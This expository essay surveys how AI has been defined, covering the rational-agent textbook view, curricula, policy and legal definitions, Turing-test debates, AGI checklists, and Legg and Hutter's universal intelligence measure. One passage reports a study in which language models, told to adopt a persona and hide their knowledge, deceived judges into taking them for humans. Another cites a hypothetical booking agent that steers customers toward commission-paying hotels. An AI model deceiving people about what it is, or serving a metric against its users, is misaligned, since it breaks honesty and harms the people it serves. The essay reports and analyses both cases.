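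George Luger kept a different structure for his textbook. Its opening chapter, *AI: Early History and Applications*, begins with Prometheus and Aristotle and follows the rationalist and empiricist traditions in philosophy. Luger illustrated the rationalist tradition with early robot planners, which proved theorems about a world described in logic. Russell and Norvig would have called these robots goal-based agents.

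### What computing students had to learn

The Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society periodically recommend what a computer science degree should cover. Their 2001 curriculum described AI as the design and analysis of autonomous agents that perceive their environment and act rationally toward their assigned tasks. This is close to Russell and Norvig's view, but it had little effect on what the curriculum required. Nine of the ten compulsory hours on AI went to search and knowledge representation, and the other covered some history and philosophy, including the difference between optimal and human-like behaviour.

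The optional unit on agents covered agent architectures, intentions and commitments, decision theory, and software assistants. Students who took it had to explain how an agent differs from other kinds of intelligent system. That question makes little sense under Russell and Norvig's definition, which treats every intelligent system as an agent. The committee seems to have used "agent" broadly to describe the field and more narrowly for one of its specialities.

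The 2013 curriculum reversed this arrangement. It described AI as the study of problems that are difficult or impractical to solve by traditional methods, and mentioned autonomous agents only as one application. But it moved the nature of agents into the core. Students now had to learn about reflex, goal-based and utility-based agents, and to say whether a problem was fully observable, deterministic or static. These are Russell and Norvig's categories. A fuller unit on agents remained optional.

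The 2023 curriculum kept this approach and added learning-based and embodied agents to the core topics. Students were also asked to distinguish AI from machine learning and deep learning. Over those two decades, the committees stopped defining AI as the study of agents but required more students to learn the vocabulary of agents.

### How many universities used the book

In 2003, Russell and Norvig's publisher reported that more than 600 universities in 60 countries had adopted the first edition. By April 2010, Russell and Norvig's website listed 1,178 schools. In October 2013, MIRI (2013), an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, put the figure at 1,200 universities and called the book by far the dominant textbook in the field. The website listed 1,549 schools by December 2023.

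The list covers schools that have adopted the book at some point, so it may include some that later stopped using it. It also does not show which chapters they taught. The publisher advertised the second edition both as "a unified, agent-based approach to AI" and as flexible enough to suit different instructors. Only three of the 27 chapter titles on the publisher's page contain the word "agents". A lecturer could teach search, logic and learning from the other chapters much as they would from an older textbook.

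Some lecturers changed the framework when they taught it. Course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison use the four-way classification of AI but list "satisficing" methods, which Simon had proposed as an alternative to maximizing, under acting rationally.

### What researchers and policymakers meant by AI

Krafft, Young and colleagues ran two surveys of AI researchers in 2019 for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), recruiting mainly through AI mailing lists. They sorted the answers into Russell and Norvig's four categories and called a definition "ideal" if it fell into either of the two rational ones.

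Only 18 of the 98 researchers in the first survey wrote a definition, which was optional. Thirteen of those definitions (72%) were of the ideal type. The coders initially agreed on only 56% of the definitions and settled the rest by discussion. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose between ready-made answers. About two-thirds preferred the ideal type, both when picking the best of four sample definitions (65%) and when picking the most important category (66%). Further samples recruited through social media and personal contacts gave similar results.

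These results suggest that most of the researchers surveyed did not define AI by comparison with people, but they do not show that two-thirds of AI researchers accepted the rational-agent definition. The ideal type also includes people who see AI as correct reasoning, and the sample definitions were loose. The one for ideal thought, from Google, described AI as "computer programming that learns and adapts", without mentioning agents or any standard of success. The one for ideal behaviour, from the European Commission, described systems that analyse their environment and act to achieve specific goals, but did not require the best action.

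Policy documents, by contrast, tended to define AI by comparing it with humans. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 English-language documents from governments, companies and other organizations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of AI researchers' definitions. One research institute avoided choosing between human and rational definitions by defining AI as all four of Russell and Norvig's categories together.

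Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by its likeness to humans would lead regulators to focus on hypothetical machines instead of those already in use. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers were based on AI, though these machines are nothing like a person.

### Official definitions

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI gave the definition closest to the textbook's. The group wrote that intelligence is a vague concept and that AI researchers mostly use rationality instead, citing Russell and Norvig. It defined AI systems as ones that perceive their environment, interpret and reason about what they perceive, and decide on the best action for achieving a given goal. It added that real systems have only bounded rationality because their time and computing power are limited.

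The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted its own definition the same year and revised it in 2023. Its experts had also started from Russell and Norvig's account of an agent, but the final text does not mention rationality.

| Definition | Where the objective comes from | What the system does | Does it aim for the best action? |
|---|---|---|---|
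| EU expert group, 2019 | Someone gives the system a complex goal | Perceives, reasons and acts | Yes |
| OECD, 2019 | People define the objectives | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment | Not required |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs, including content | Not required |

Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 wording partly because it made clear that an AI system's goals are human goals. The 2023 revision dropped the phrase "human-defined" and covers systems whose objectives nobody has written down. Its use of the word "content" also makes it easier to include chatbots and image generators. The EU's AI Act of 2024 closely followed the OECD's revised text, so the expert group's "best action" never became part of the law's definition.

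US law drew more directly on the textbook's classification. A 2018 defence act gives five alternative definitions of AI. One covers systems designed to think or act like a human, and another covers systems "designed to act rationally", including intelligent software agents. Aspen Digital, a policy organization, says the definition that other policies most often adopt by reference, without changes, comes from early US defence policy.

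Many official definitions are much less precise. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviewed 100 of them from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used a definition that would count a sundial as AI, and another third had no definition. Russell and Norvig accepted that a clock counts as an agent, but legislators need a definition that excludes most machines.

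The textbook's definition has also reached legal scholarship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) begins by quoting it beside a legal definition of an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf. Desai and Riedl argue that the shared word is misleading. The law requires a human agent to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they find neither requirement in computer science's theory of agents. A booking program could score well on its performance measure while steering customers toward hotels that pay a commission, if the measure does not penalize this.

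### When did the agent view become dominant?

Histories of AI disagree about when the field adopted this view. Ahuja (2013), in *Man and Machine*, held that it was widely accepted by the end of the 1990s, citing three textbooks, including Luger's, as evidence for the date. In Ahuja's account, pressure for practical results had split AI into specialities by the end of the 1970s, and defining AI as the study of agents then let researchers work on separate problems without agreeing on a single method. This explanation is plausible, although Russell and Norvig intended the definition to bring the subfields together, which is almost the opposite role.

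Russell and Norvig once gave a similar date. The history of AI in their third edition has a section on the emergence of intelligent agents "(1995–present)", a period that starts the year their book first came out. They dropped that section from the fourth edition. In that edition's opening section, *What Is AI?*, they write instead that the rational-agent approach has prevailed throughout most of the field's history. They say that agents in the early decades used logic and made definite plans to reach specific goals, while later ones used probability and learning to seek the best expected outcome.

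Some evidence supports the longer history. McCarthy designed the advice taker in 1958 to act on its conclusions, and by the late 1960s researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had a robot, Shakey, that perceived its surroundings and planned its movements. But until the mid to late 1980s, mainstream AI researchers paid fairly little attention to building complete agents. Many of the best-known programs proved theorems, answered questions or advised doctors. They count as agents only because the definition is broad enough to include almost any program with inputs and outputs.

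The two histories differ partly because they define a rational agent differently. The approach is as old as the field if a rational agent is any system that people build to achieve a goal. It is more recent if the system must maximize expected performance, because most early work relied on logic and did not do this. The later date also fits how researchers described their own work. Newell was unusual in 1980 in putting an agent and a principle of rationality at the centre of a theory of AI, and even he rejected expected utility.

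### What textbooks show about research

Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, tried to find out what AI researchers did, as opposed to how they defined their field. Sweeney classified 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and found that 987 of them, or 99%, aimed at ideal thought or behaviour. Only 27 directly fitted the aim of building machines that behave like humans, which Sweeney considered the most common expectation of AI. (Some works must have fitted both descriptions, since the two counts add up to more than 996.)

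The count supports the longer history less strongly than it appears to, because Russell and Norvig chose the works. Authors who saw AI as the study of human thought would have cited different ones, and Sweeney also found that textbooks published only a few years apart had few references in common. The count shows that the research Russell and Norvig cited mostly used mathematical standards, but not that the researchers were trying to build rational agents. A paper on a faster method of proving theorems counts as ideal thought even if its author never considered an agent.

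Textbooks are better evidence of what students learned and how their authors wanted the field to look than of what practitioners did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that if AI is whatever its practitioners do, the field was active before it got its name in 1956. One could study those practitioners directly by sampling research papers without relying on a textbook's bibliography, but would still have to decide which papers were about AI. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, by Murdick, Dunham and Melot, found that this choice can strongly affect the results. In their example, a simple model comparing countries in AI gave different answers depending on how analysts identified the relevant research.

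## Imitating people: the aim that rational action replaced

The aim of building machines that behave like people is older than the name "artificial intelligence", but Sweeney found that few of the works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook directly pursued it. Some researchers wanted programs that think the way people do, and others wanted programs that could pass for people in conversation. Russell and Norvig classify these as separate aims.

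### Matching a student's dead ends

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which it compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a new goal of making that possible. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent taking a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a new goal.

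To find out whether people solve problems this way, Newell and Simon asked a student to think aloud while turning one string of symbols into another, using twelve rules. The starting string was (R ⊃ ¬P) · (¬R ⊃ Q) and the target was ¬(¬Q · P). The student did not know that this was a problem in logic, where ⊃ means "if… then", · means "and" and ¬ means "not".

The student first considered a rule that throws away half of the string, then rejected it because the target contains both P and Q and each half has only one of them. GPS tried the same rule and rejected it for the same reason. Both then tried to apply a rule that pulls out a term shared by the two halves. They replaced each ⊃ with ∨ ("or"), which gave (¬R ∨ ¬P) · (R ∨ Q), but the rule still did not fit because R had a negation sign in only one half. Changing that sign brought back the ⊃, so neither could apply the rule.

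Comparing a record of someone's speech with a program's steps became known as protocol analysis. The program succeeded if it took the same steps as the person, including the useless ones, so a program that found the answer immediately would have been a worse theory of this student. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had already described a program as a theory that predicts which problems someone will solve and roughly how the times taken to solve them will compare. Newell and Simon also ruled out processes that people cannot carry out, such as very rapid arithmetic.

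The match was imperfect. The student changed both halves of the string together, while GPS changed them one at a time. The student also looked back and noticed that changing the second half had been a mistake, which GPS could not do.

A bigger problem is that researchers could revise a program to match the record better, so a good match proves little. Predicting what another person will do is a harder test. People may also leave out or misreport some of their thoughts. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that saying one's thoughts aloud is usually reliable as long as nobody asks for explanations. That is a fair defence of the student's record, but the student still couldn't report processes they were unaware of.

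### Turing's game

Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains. In 1950 he proposed asking instead how well a computer could play a parlour game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with a judge, and each tries to persuade the judge that they are the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. In the best-known version, the judge has to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

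*Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* points out that Turing always called his proposal a game, and that commentators who renamed it a test brought it closer to a definition of intelligence than he had intended. At least one textbook, by Matt Ginsberg in 1993, went further and defined AI as the enterprise of building a symbol-processing system that can reliably pass the Turing test.

Patrick Hayes, who had worked with McCarthy on the logical approach to AI, wanted the field to drop the goal of imitating people. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), he and Ford argued that the imitation game is a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, but a better judge might have found one. The game also cannot measure partial progress, since a player who gives the wrong impression a tenth of the time will nearly always lose.

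They also objected that the game rewards deception. A machine has to hide any talent that people lack, so its builders would end up with "an artificial con artist". This had already begun to happen at the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test with a prize. One winning program was written to mistype words and then correct them at human speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) had concluded that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

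The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought such contests had little to do with the real test. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, Harnad (1992) defended indistinguishability from people as a scientific criterion. We judge that other people have minds from how they behave, and Harnad saw no reason to demand more of a machine that could do everything a person can do, for as long as a person can do it. This standard rules out tricks such as mistyping, but it also makes the goal much harder to reach.

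### Birds and aeroplanes

Hayes and Ford compared AI with the history of flight. When nobody knew how birds stayed up, it made sense to copy feathers and flapping, if only to find out which parts mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers separated the problem into lift, stability, control and power, and solved each by whatever means worked. Russell and Norvig added that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building a machine that flies enough like a pigeon to fool other pigeons.

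The real history is a little less tidy, since watching buzzards gave Wilbur Wright the idea of twisting an aircraft's wings to keep it level. The comparison also depends on a clear test of success, which AI lacked. Anyone could see whether a flying machine had left the ground, so engineers could stop imitating birds and still know what they were trying to achieve. Russell and Norvig's performance measure provides such a test for a particular task, once someone has written the measure down. Hayes and Ford proposed something looser, "the engineering of cognition", and accepted that the meaning of "cognition" would change as the science advanced.

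The comparison with flight also does little to weaken the case for GPS, because Newell and Simon were studying how people think. Hayes and Ford answered that building a replica of a person is a poor way to understand people too, just as aerodynamics explains a gull's wing better than a mechanical gull would.

### What cognitive scientists thought AI had lost

In the 1980s, Newell developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support everything a mind does. When none of its rules settles what to do next, Soar creates a goal of resolving the difficulty and stores the result as a new rule. Newell had complained in 1973 that psychologists explained one experiment at a time and that their explanations never added up to a theory of the mind. A cognitive architecture has to handle chess, arithmetic and language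 with the same machinery. The rational-agent definition doesn't require this, so a designer can use a different method for each task.

John Anderson's ACT-R makes more precise predictions. In ACT-R, each stored fact has an activation that falls with the time since its last use, and facts with lower activation take longer to recall. If someone has used a fact only once and nothing else affects it, recall time is proportional to the square root of the time since then, under the usual settings. A fact used four hours ago therefore takes twice as long to recall as one used an hour ago. Although an engineer would normally regard this delay as a defect, Anderson argued that human memory fades in roughly the way it should if its job is to keep the most useful facts ready, so an account of human thought can also be an account of rational behaviour.

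Pat Langley, who worked on both machine learning and cognitive architectures, argued in a series of papers that AI had given up its original ambition. Researchers competed to improve scores on narrow tasks, and few studied how reasoning, planning and language fit together in one system. Langley wanted them to draw on psychology again, without insisting that every program reproduce experimental data. Langley's criticism of the field seems right, but the rational-agent definition is not obviously to blame, since Russell and Norvig also wanted researchers to think about whole agents.

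Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that AI is valuable for making theories of the mind precise, and that systems that merely resemble people are "decoys" that distort our view of ourselves. They also offered a proof that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data, because any such method would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data, since real human behaviour may have structure that makes it easier to learn. The argument about decoys does not depend on the proof, because two systems can give the same answers by different methods. Newell and Simon compared steps as well as solutions for this reason.

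### Learning to write what people write

Language models brought imitation back as an engineering method. Companies first train these models to predict text, most of it written by people. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next.

Suppose nine writers in ten name Canberra as the capital of Australia and one names Sydney. A model that gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10% has an average penalty of about 0.33. If it gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1%, the average penalty rises to about 0.47, even though the model is more confident in the correct answer. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each answer, including the wrong one.

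Companies then train the model further on answers that people rate highly or that a program can check. The standard at that stage is closer to a performance measure, and the model can improve by doing better than the people whose text it learned from.

### A controlled Turing test

In an early experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges talked to one witness at a time, either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the harder version, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to decide which is the person.

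The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two sets of instructions. One mainly told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The other also gave it the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and doesn't know very much. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that judges were not just guessing.

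| System | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen as the human by Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time. This answers Hayes and Ford's complaint about experiments that detect nothing, because the result is well above the 50% expected from guessing. But a perfect imitation would also score 50%. The higher score means that the model differed from the people, and that judges tended to mistake the difference for a sign that the model was human.

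The results support the complaint about con artists. The models did much better when told to hide what they knew, and judges who chose a witness because it *lacked* knowledge were among the most accurate. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and measures intelligence only indirectly. These models are now old, and newer ones might need less help. Hayes and Ford had also written that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless". Chatbots have shown how useful it is for a machine to handle ordinary language, but few customers want one that hides what it knows.

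### Human abilities as a checklist

The human standard has also returned in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that is not limited to particular tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that is at least as mentally versatile and capable as a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of a system's score, and a system reaches AGI at 100%.

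GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines how the result depends on the way the scores are combined. An ordinary average gives GPT-5 its 57%, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives it zero.

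Tests designed for people may also be less informative when a machine takes them. A person who defines difficult words well tends to do well on other tests too, so a few short tests can indicate a wide range of abilities. But a model trained on text can know every word in the dictionary and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. This is a good reason to test each ability separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but it doesn't show that the ten abilities they chose are the right ones for machines.

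They also treat some ways of getting the right answer as workarounds that hide a weakness, such as searching the web to make up for unreliable recall. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, a taxi that looks up a street is as good as one that remembers it, provided it arrives as quickly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether the adapter counts as part of the system being tested depends on which definition is used.

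Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI was inclined to agree. Neither defined the term, as the AGI Society noted. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses it to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His colleague Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hassabis's standard is much higher, since hardly any well-educated adult could have derived general relativity.

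### A target or a minimum?

These definitions use people differently from Turing's game or GPS, as one inhuman talent shows.

| Standard | Effect of multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly |
|---|---|
| Simulating human thought | Makes the program a worse model of a person |
| Turing test | Gives the machine away unless it hides the talent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' definition | Helps up to full marks for arithmetic, then makes no difference |
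| Rational agent | Helps whenever it raises the expected score |

For Newell and Simon, and in Turing's game, human performance was a target that a machine could miss by being too good, but in the recent definitions it is a minimum. A list of human abilities is therefore one more performance measure. It specifies which tasks a general system should be able to do, which Russell and Norvig left open, and it is compatible with their choice of rational action. People are the obvious source for such a list because there is no other working example, just as birds were once the obvious model for a wing.

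The training of language models is a more serious departure, because the models are trained to imitate human text, at least at first. But companies adopted this method because it produced capable systems, and they then train those systems to do things that most people can't.

A standard based on people also becomes less informative as machines meet it in some respects but not others. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A system could produce such a proof and still fall short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if it could not form lasting memories. Two decades earlier, Legg and Marcus Hutter had avoided this difficulty by defining intelligence as success across a wide range of environments, without reference to people.

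## Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence

Under Russell and Norvig's definition, researchers can judge which of two agents is better only after choosing a performance measure and an environment. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to remove that choice by adding up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate. Russell and Norvig had offered rational action as an aim for AI research. Legg and Hutter made the stronger claim that intelligence means success at achieving goals, in people and animals as well as machines.

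### From ten definitions to one

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed good judgement and adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg wrote of the skill to achieve whatever one wants in life. These definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment, imply some notion of success, and emphasize learning, which matters only if the environment can surprise the individual. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

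The ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter picked similar ones. They discussed others separately, including a statement by 52 experts that lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. In their view, these abilities help an agent achieve goals, so their definition covers them without naming them. H. Woodrow's definition, "capacity to acquire capacity", was harder to fit, because under it a child who knows little but learns fast may be more intelligent than an adult. Legg and Hutter agreed that learning quickly matters more than already knowing the answer, but their formula rewards both in the same way.

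### Adding up every environment

To express the sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter used the framework of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to increase the total. Rewards let an experimenter set a task without explaining it, as treats do for a dog trainer. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets $1 if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. An "environment" in this sense includes the task as well as the surroundings.

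An agent's score in one environment is its expected total reward, but the total depends on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a time limit or a rate at which later rewards lose value by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The relative value of early and late rewards is then part of how each environment is defined.

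There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

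They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long record of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An environment is simple if a short program can simulate it, and its weight halves with each extra bit:

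Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, E is the set of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy example with only two environments and made-up scores shows how the formula works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
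|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A's universal intelligence is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, and agent B's is 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.091. A ranks higher because X has four times the weight of Y, although B's unweighted total is higher.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter argued that it would score lower than a program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

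### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, with a starting weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>. After each step, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that best predicted what it observed. To choose an action, it works out everything that could follow under every hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is Russell and Norvig's ideal rational agent with reward as the performance measure and a preference for short programs as the built-in knowledge.

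AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. Like the taxi that checks a traffic report, it tries something new when the information is likely to raise later rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence.

AIXI's first place is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from Hutter's earlier theory of AIXI. AIXI maximizes a weighted average, and the measure ranks agents by that same average. A specialized program can still beat AIXI at a particular task.

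No computer can run AIXI. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Even if the length of each environment's shortest program were known, working through every possible future would take far too much computation.

AIXI also cannot model a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about and share it with other such agents.

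### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the abstract computer that runs the programs the reference machine. If this machine works like Lisp, a language for handling lists, environments with a list structure have short programs and so count for more. A machine that works like Prolog would give more weight to environments that follow logical rules.

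Changing the machine can reverse a ranking, though for many purposes the choice hardly matters. A program for one machine will run on another through an interpreter, so switching machines changes any complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. Suppose another machine gives X a complexity of 5 and Y a complexity of 3. Neither has changed by more than two bits, but agent A now scores about 0.041 (0.9/32 + 0.1/8) and agent B about 0.128 (0.5/32 + 0.9/8), which makes B the more intelligent agent.

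Legg and Hutter knew this could happen but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people chose simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect is not guaranteed to be minor, even for AIXI. If AIXI uses an unsuitable machine to weight its hypotheses, its score on the original machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among its merits in 2007.

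The proof relies on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. For example, AIXI might drive a taxi, with a reference machine that gives a weight of 99% to one strange hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the taxi earns its usual rewards as long as it keeps driving round the block, but if it ever does anything else, it earns nothing from then on. If driving round the block has an expected reward of 0.05, AIXI will keep circling, because any other route has an expected reward of at most 0.01. This limit holds because AIXI gives only a 1% chance that the hypothesis is false, and total reward cannot exceed 1. While the taxi circles, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the alternatives, so nothing AIXI observes can lower the 99% weight.

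A program that only predicts does not have this problem, because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the number of mistakes such a program makes only by a constant. An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Forcing it to explore more can remove the dependence on the machine in the long run, but Leike and Hutter point out that the agent would then have to try things it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

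Nobody has found a principled way to pick the machine either. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but proved that the procedure never converges. The measure therefore still depends on a choice of the kind Legg and Hutter set out to remove.

### A test made of random programs

The machines in those proofs are contrived, and a plainer one might still give sensible scores. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) had already tried one based on BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. They generated random programs and used each as an environment. This avoids calculating K, because each extra bit halves the chance that a random generator will produce a particular program. A simple average over the sample therefore gives shorter programs more weight.

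Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps to respond. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracked the average reward of each action but ignored its observations, then three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn.

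Small changes to the machine, such as the number of symbols it used, left the results much the same. This is encouraging, but all the variations were of one machine, and the agents were simple enough for the researchers to guess in advance how they would rank. Legg and Veness found many of the environments generated by programs of about 30 symbols "quite incomprehensible", which makes it hard to judge whether success in them matters.

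### Are simple environments more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticize the weighting. They welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They find the word "simplicity" vague, and observe that nature contains both simple and complex things, such as particles and the galaxies they form.

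The galaxy example is weak, because a short program can have intricate output, and Kolmogorov complexity would count a galaxy as simple if a few laws were enough to generate it. Legg and Hutter's definition of simplicity is also precise once someone has chosen a machine. But no fact about the world seems to determine that choice, so Dominitz and Manski are right that the weights lack a foundation.

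Some weighting is still hard to avoid. If the weights of infinitely many environments have a finite total, they must eventually become very small, though they need not halve with each extra bit of description length. Dominitz and Manski prefer to begin by eliminating any option that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one possible environment. Leike and Hutter proved that this step eliminates nothing when the possibilities include every computable environment, because for any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. A decision maker would need another rule to choose among the policies.

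### Skill or the ability to acquire it?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by supplying built-in knowledge or training data. A program that stores a good move for each of enough game situations can play well by looking up the closest match, without learning anything useful for other tasks. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but less skilled players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

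Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has encountered before. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

This criticism applies only partly to Legg and Hutter's measure, since skill at a single game adds almost nothing to the total, and a slow learner loses reward in every unfamiliar environment. But the score doesn't depend on where skill comes from. An agent could earn nearly the top score by looking up AIXI's early moves in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter would call that agent intelligent, while Chollet would credit whoever filled in the table, as Russell and Norvig credited the clockmaker.

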